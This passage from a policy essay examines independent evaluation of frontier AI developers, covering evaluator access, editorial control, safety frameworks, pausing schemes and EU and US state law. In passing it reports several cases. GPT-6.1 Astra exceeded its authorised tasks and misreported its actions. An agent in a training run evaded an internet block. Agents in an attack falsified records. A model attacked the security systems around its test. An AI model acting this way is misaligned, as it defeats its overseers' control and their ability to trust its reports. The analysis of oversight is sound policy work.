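Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

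Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until it had built a working relationship with them. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

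These replies leave developers with considerable control. New evaluators have the least bargaining power, and Anthropic's policy gives them the least freedom. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential. One existing contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and a broad definition of "confidential" could cover most of what an evaluator learns.

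The companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The harder cases arise when readers can't judge a risk without the facts a competitor would most like to know.

The precautions under discussion could interfere with an evaluation. One was to have company employees observe evaluators as they worked. This might stop an evaluator from copying trade secrets, but a worried engineer is unlikely to speak frankly in front of a colleague sent to watch. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time, which would make it harder for the same person to compare the developers' practices.

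METR's October proposals address some of these problems. Private interviews would let employees speak without a manager or observer in the room. Timely publication would stop a developer from delaying a report until it could no longer affect any decision. Reports would also disclose redactions and any limits on the evaluators' access, which would keep readers from mistaking an incomplete examination for a clean result while still letting a developer protect its secrets.

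A developer can also shape a report without having a veto. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that in some drafting and redaction decisions they had considered the risk that a harsher report could deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident.

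That concern is understandable, and it may have served the public if it preserved access for later investigations. But readers cannot tell how much milder the report became, because evaluators who soften their own sentences leave no redactions to disclose. No publication right fully solves this, though the pressure would ease if developers could not refuse the next investigation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

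Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three later criticised the company's agreements with evaluators.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a company statement that its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. OpenAI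 denied ever dismissing employees for raising concerns.

The Wall Street Journal later reported more details, which Free Press Journal summarised in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a September article about Astra, which reportedly used a design that made its reasoning less visible to humans. It suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, where some messages were set to disappear.

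The researchers deny leaking anything and believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

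The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, and the researchers may not know everything it found. Both sides seem to agree that some material left the company. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing materials, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI accused him of contacting a third party through "unsanctioned channels". The dispute is partly about what counted as sensitive and which channels employees were allowed to use.

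Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to help evaluators. Wang worries that they will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Balesni said that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones. Both have an interest in portraying the dismissals as harmful, but an employee who does not know what could get them fired has an obvious reason to say less.

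Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, and through which channels, would help both sides. They could protect anyone who follows them from retaliation, and would make it easier for the company to show that someone had broken them. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. It signed a new agreement with METR in November, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to end that relationship has not come true.

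### Later employment

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. AI evaluators face the same temptation because developers employ many of the people who do similar work.

Bank supervision and auditing deal with this through cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues cite a US law that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work from an institution they examined. Another US law in effect keeps senior audit staff out of top financial jobs at a client for a year.

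Charnock and colleagues propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor of the company under review. This would do little for the evaluator's independence, since the evaluator could still accept a job from the company itself. A rule modelled on banking would have to cover that company as well. Barring moves to both would seriously restrict evaluators in such a small field, and they might reasonably expect to be paid for accepting it.

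Cooling-off periods also cannot remove existing friendships. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met. It therefore seems more realistic to disclose such ties and keep the most closely connected people off an assessment than to look for evaluators who know nobody in the industry.

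### How much six people can cover

METR's team at Anthropic has six members, while the leading developers employ thousands. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of established procedure.

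METR could not easily send many more people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its six-person team at Anthropic is already more than a tenth of them. Teams of the same size at five developers would take 30 people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

A small team can still check a large company's claims if it chooses its samples well. Suppose it picks 300 monitoring alerts at random and finds that staff handled all of them properly. If staff had mishandled 1% of all alerts, the chance of such a clean sample would be

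0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate of mishandling is below 1%, whether the company had 30,000 alerts or three million. This works only if the company supplies a complete list of alerts and the evaluators choose the sample themselves.

Sampling can also deter misconduct. If evaluators examined a random tenth of the company's safety systems every quarter, they would have a 34% chance of examining any particular one within a year (1 − 0.9⁴). A manager who knew that a system was faulty might fix it instead of risking discovery. This works only if the manager cares about being caught and cannot predict which systems the evaluators will examine.

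Deterrence does not help with faults that nobody at the company knows about, such as the labelling flaw at Anthropic. METR found that flaw by attacking the monitoring, and random samples of records would probably have missed it. Six people can do this work on only a few systems at a time, so their findings, though valuable, are little evidence about the systems they have not reached.

Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, notes that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do some of the work. AI agents can read more material than any human team, but they made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, so somebody has to check their work. Strict rules on evaluators' commercial ties and later jobs would make recruitment even harder, so anyone who wants many independent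 evaluators will have to pay to train new ones.

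## How a finding becomes a condition on deployment

A finding affects a release only if someone has decided which results would matter and someone acts on the finding. Safety frameworks usually link the result to the action through an *if-then commitment*: if a model reaches a specified level of capability, specified safeguards become a deployment condition, which the developer must meet before using the model internally or releasing it.

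### From threshold to decision

A finding becomes a condition on deployment in four steps. Someone sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-protected computer systems. Someone then judges whether the model has reached it. If it has, someone decides which safeguards are necessary and whether they work. Finally, someone decides whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

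The evidence can be a test result, which shows whether a model does a particular thing under particular conditions. It can also be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has described its new outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi). The four claims that Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI, from harmless training incentives to reliable detection, show what the parts of a safety case might look like.

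A reviewer can be less confident in a safety case's conclusion than in any of the claims that support it. If the conclusion depends on four claims and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the four 5% chances of error could add up to 20%, so the reviewer might be only 80% confident in the conclusion.

What happens at each step depends a good deal on who is in charge of it:

| Step | Developer decides | Outside evaluator decides | State agency decides |
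|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Can change it at any time | Can apply the same one to several developers | Can bind every developer, but may be slow to update it |
| Judging the evidence | Knows the model best, but has money at stake | Has less reason to favour the model, but needs access | Can demand evidence if the law allows, but needs expertise |
| Requiring safeguards | Can tailor them to the product, or settle for cheap ones | Can test whether they work | Can require them of competitors too |
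| Deciding on release | Can act quickly, or override its own staff | Has only the power the developer grants by contract | Can use legal penalties, but may face political pressure |

At present, developers make most of these decisions themselves.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as an if-then commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In the policy's words, quoted by PC Gamer, this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

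Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

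The argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone does nothing to make its competitors' models safer. But a safety pledge matters most when it is hard to keep, and competition is one of the main things that make it hard. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, according to thezvi, and some now trust no developer's safety commitments.

Anthropic did not need an outsider's approval to change its policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outsiders a role in reviewing the company's risk reports, and has sections on how to select reviewers and what access they get. That role is limited, since METR's judgement that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold did not bind the company.

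Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May. Some revision is sensible in a field that changes this quickly, but a threshold the company can rewrite constrains it only weakly. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on what the company believes, so outsiders cannot check whether the condition has been met.

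### OpenAI releases a "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

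On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, and it extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive this designation.

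OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

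The designation called for safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. In tests that tried to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters for requests that got past these refusals, and monitoring that could stop a suspicious task. It also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

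OpenAI then judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted what most customers could do with it, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework in August, after Astra had neared the threshold.

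Outside testers could have changed the outcome only by persuading OpenAI, which released Astra despite the doubts about its safety that 80,000 Hours described.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the plan in late September because the model had done worse than its predecessor in some internal alignment tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

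Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Part of the problem was that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence on difficult tasks against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

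This decision is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, even when stopping is costly. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out. The decision also concerned the model's behavior, not only dangerous abilities such as hacking.

The public accounts credit the decision to OpenAI's own safety team and mention no outside evaluator. An outsider might have found the same faults but could not have required OpenAI to act on them. An outsider also could not have objected if OpenAI had quietly accepted a lower standard, because the company did not publish a pass mark for these tests.

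### When a government steps in

A state can act without the developer's agreement. On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to block foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

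Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order had an immediate effect that no evaluator could have achieved. But by Anthropic's account, it concerned who could use the models, and the company could not have complied by passing a safety test. The case shows that a government can stop a product, but it shows much less about whether a government could run a process in which evidence of danger leads to a proportionate response.

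Courts could also make an outside evaluator's work a condition of release, even if the evaluator has no legal power of its own. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety verification.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is an early proposal for having developers pause in response to test results. It is meant to solve the problem that a developer who pauses alone may fall behind, which Anthropic later gave as its reason for dropping its pledge.

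Their scheme begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. Other developers receive a warning and pause similar work. During the pause, the original developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. The pause also covers publication of related research, which could help others build the same capability.

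The paper sets out four versions:

| Version | Who tests | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract between developers, with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all participating developers | Each developer's contract with the auditor | The auditor |
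| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The law, enforced by a regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the first version the easiest to arrange but would prefer any of the others. A contract between developers makes the commitment binding, but a company could break it and pay the penalty. The contract might also violate competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. A mutual auditor could reduce this legal risk by passing on warnings without the companies talking to one another. Alaga and Schuett find this version especially promising for the near term, although they think the law should eventually require developers to pause.

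The paper named ARC Evals (now METR) as the only candidate for mutual auditor at the time. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of the arrangement exists. But neither company has agreed to stop when METR reports a failure at the other, and that commitment is what would make a finding a condition on deployment.

A developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a shared pause to catch up, and a leader might want one to hold back its competitors. If companies kept improving their methods on small models during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ended. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so even a pause devoted to safety research might not stop capabilities from advancing. The paper suggests limiting the data and computing power used for such research, and acknowledges that its case rests on plausibility, since nobody had tried the scheme.

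### Where to set the threshold

A threshold that is too low would hold up harmless models, and one that is too high would let dangerous ones through. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *D* the cost of a delay that would fix the problem. Delay is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *D*, or *p* > *D*/*H*.

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the developer should wait whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. In the hypothetical test described earlier, a model that passed still had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should wait even after a pass.

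A developer may reach a different answer because it bears most of the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on others. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, it would wait only when the chance of that harm was above 10%. This is a strong reason not to let even an honest developer set the threshold.

Thresholds also need a margin because models improve between tests. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and evaluators test for it every two months, it could grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, between tests. To catch the ability before it reaches the dangerous level, the threshold would have to be about 70% of that level, and lower still if the safeguards took months to build.

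The conditions for resuming work after a pause should probably be stricter than those for continuing it. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a model that has triggered a pause may need to pass a harder and more varied set of tests. Otherwise a developer could make a small change that gets the model just under the threshold and carry on.

It is also unclear what to measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared standards that would limit how far AI surpasses human abilities. The company favours thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Such a general measure might catch a powerful model whose dangers nobody had thought to test for. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard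 to compare between developers and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

### Inconclusive results and the burden of proof

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a rule must cover unclear results. METR's usual method gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If a rule required extra safeguards once the time horizon reached 20 hours, the model would avoid them if the rule used the best estimate, but not if the developer had to show that the model was below the threshold.

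OpenAI used the second approach when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Even before any of its models had reached High, it planned as though each new one might (OpenAI). Its November proposal would similarly require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these requirements.

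The burden of proof also affects how developers treat evaluators. A developer has little reason to give testers more than four days if the release goes ahead after an inconclusive result, but a strong reason to give them more time and better access if such a result delays it. OpenAI does not seem to have treated the outside testers' uncertainty about Astra with the same caution as its own.

A strict burden of proof could also block a useful model indefinitely, since nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous ability. A workable rule would need to state how much evidence is enough. A developer could release the model to a limited group with stronger monitoring, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, while testing continued.

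### Conditions on internal use

Alaga and Schuett wrote in 2023 that most dangerous scenarios required public deployment, though they recognised that internal use, leaks and theft also posed risks. Their first claim looks too optimistic after the Hugging Face incident, because the main model involved was never meant for release.

OpenAI now sets conditions before release too, and the Critical designation requires safeguards during development. But Jain said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which implies that a model could fall short of it and still be acceptable for internal work. A lower bar for internal use makes some sense because employees are fewer and better known to the company than the public, though it makes less sense when the risk is unauthorised actions by the model, since an agent inside the company may have access to more valuable systems.

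A single review before internal deployment would not be enough. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A useful condition would therefore specify how quickly staff must be able to shut a model down, as well as how the model must perform before deployment.

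Outsiders would find conditions on internal use harder to enforce than conditions on release, because launches are public but only people inside the company can see when an engineer first gives a new model access to the company's code. An embedded evaluator could check this if the agreement covered that model.

### Undoing a release

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 immediately because customers used it through the company's own systems. A developer in that position can also remove one feature, cut off one group of users or strengthen a filter. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built their work around it, which may make the developer reluctant to do so.

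Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Users can run them on their own computers without the developer's monitoring or filters, and can train away the model's refusals. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participants in their scheme to keep frontier models behind an API, but they support open release for the vast majority of models.

If a developer plans to publish the weights, the evaluation has to assume that every safeguard that depends on the developer's servers will be lost, so a pass with the filters on would be irrelevant. The evidence of safety should also be stronger than for a hosted model, because publication can't be undone. One option is to offer the model through an API for a trial period and publish the weights only if no serious problem emerges, though a trial would miss abilities that users discover later by retraining the model.

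### Testing to the threshold

Any test that a model must pass before deployment gives developers a reason to focus on passing and neglect dangers the test does not cover. They might train the model on tasks similar to those in the test, choose a test it is likely to pass, or make little effort to discover its full capabilities. Alaga and Schuett call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target.

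Astra's results show that good behaviour on one test may not carry over to another, even when there is no sign of cheating. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Yet Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour it knew about without fixing the broader problem.

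Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping test questions private, revealing less about the methods, and using long evaluations in which people keep changing the challenge. These measures would make a test harder to game, but the public would find it harder to check the test, and a developer would find it harder to know what it must do to pass. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold and keep the specific tasks secret. Independent evaluators should also be free to look for dangers the threshold doesn't cover, and their findings should be able to delay deployment.

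A simpler way around a gate is to test one version of a model and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI deployed. One remedy in the paper is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An evaluator could record the hash of the tested model, and the company supplying the computers could check that the released model has the same hash. But developers often update their models, so the rule would also have to state which changes require a new test.

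## What laws and accords already require

Of the main European and American rules written for AI, only the European Union's let a regulator take a risky model off the market. US states rely mostly on disclosure, although Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Six companies have also made a joint commitment with President Trump to work with outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the commitment.

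### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

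Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Unlike today's embedded evaluators, these experts would not need the developer's invitation.

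Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

A provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would usually be exercising these powers after people had started using it. The Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market. How far it covers a model that stays inside the company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, is less clear.

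### The Code's duty to use outside evaluators

The requirement for outside testing comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. The Code details how a provider can meet its obligations under the Act. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduced. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

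Signatories must assess at least four risks before they release a model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under Appendix 3.5, they must test the model for these risks themselves and, with two exceptions, also have qualified independent evaluators test it.

One exception to outside testing covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code was published. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it more dangerous. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. A minor update might therefore need no outside tests, while a model much better at hacking than its predecessor would still need them for cyberattacks.

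The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early and cannot appoint any. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then proceed without outside tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so some searches may well fail. A developer that offered poor terms might also find no suitable applicants, although the Code requires it to provide adequate access, time and resources.

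Under the Code, evaluators should get, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought, relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. NPR reported that SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. That would be hard to reconcile with the Code's figure if OpenAI were relying on SecureBio's work to meet the Code, but OpenAI may have been relying on other evaluators who had longer.

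A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it does. It could argue that tests by its own staff are enough. NPR therefore has some basis for describing outside evaluation as something the EU recommends but does not require, though this understates what signatories have accepted. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

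Each signatory sends its full safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. It also sends a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators. The public can expect summaries at most. If a signatory judges a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, but the outside evaluators cannot veto its decision.

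### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

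The law also covers some activity before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state could therefore learn of a dangerous model long before the public does. But the developer writes the summary, and no outsider has to check it. Each violation of the law can cost a developer up to $1 million.

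New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that prohibition and follows California's approach much more closely. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

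Neither state requires an audit. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's law as rules under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned auditors. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

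### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

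Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate engrossed, the developer chooses and pays an auditor with relevant technical expertise. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

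The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for large developers. The report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general.

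The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law does not give the auditor a right to challenge redactions publicly, which METR can do at Anthropic. The redactions also apply when the state requests the report, so officials may be no better able than the public to judge what is missing.

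Another gap is that the law grants access to "materials" but does not mention interviews with staff. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger or a violation to the authorities, to a manager or to a colleague with power to investigate. It does not list auditors or other outside evaluators. An employee in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed could not rely on these protections when talking to METR, although other whistleblower laws might help.

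The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It covers the following:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or a loss of control, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

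The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report a similar attack only under the last of these categories. Some agents did falsify records, but lawyers could argue about whether they were deceiving OpenAI and whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

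The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that total. From 2027, a large developer must also file a statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. This is the closest the law comes to requiring permission, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the law does not let the state reject a model because it is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

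### How a weak framework can pass an audit

The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, rather than whether it met a standard set by someone else. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use, but largely leaves the developer to decide how strict to be.

Suppose two companies use AI agents internally. Company A promises to monitor at least half of its agents' activity and monitors 52%. Company B promises 99% and monitors 97%. An outside standard requires 95%.

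| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promised monitoring | 50% | 99% |
| Actual monitoring | 52% | 97% |
| Result against its own framework | Meets its promise | Falls short by 2 percentage points |
| Result against the outside standard | Fails by 43 percentage points | Passes |

Company A gets the better audit result even though it leaves 48% of its activity unmonitored, compared with 3% at Company B. An Illinois auditor might still find that Company B had substantially complied, but would have to report the shortfall if it was material.

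The same thing can happen with thresholds. Company A's framework might require extra safeguards only if a model can shut down a national power grid without human help. If the model fails to do this in testing, the company can release it without the safeguards, and the auditor will confirm that the company followed its procedure, even though the model may be able to break into hospital computer systems.

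Illinois can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A cautious lawyer would probably replace "99%" with "a substantial share". A company can also weaken an existing promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such changes can be significant, as when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause.

The Illinois law offers some protection against developers setting themselves weak rules, though nothing in it would require the auditor to fail Company A. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, which might make very weak rules embarrassing. The auditor also has some room for criticism when assessing internal controls. And because frameworks are public, anyone can compare Company A's promise with Company B's.

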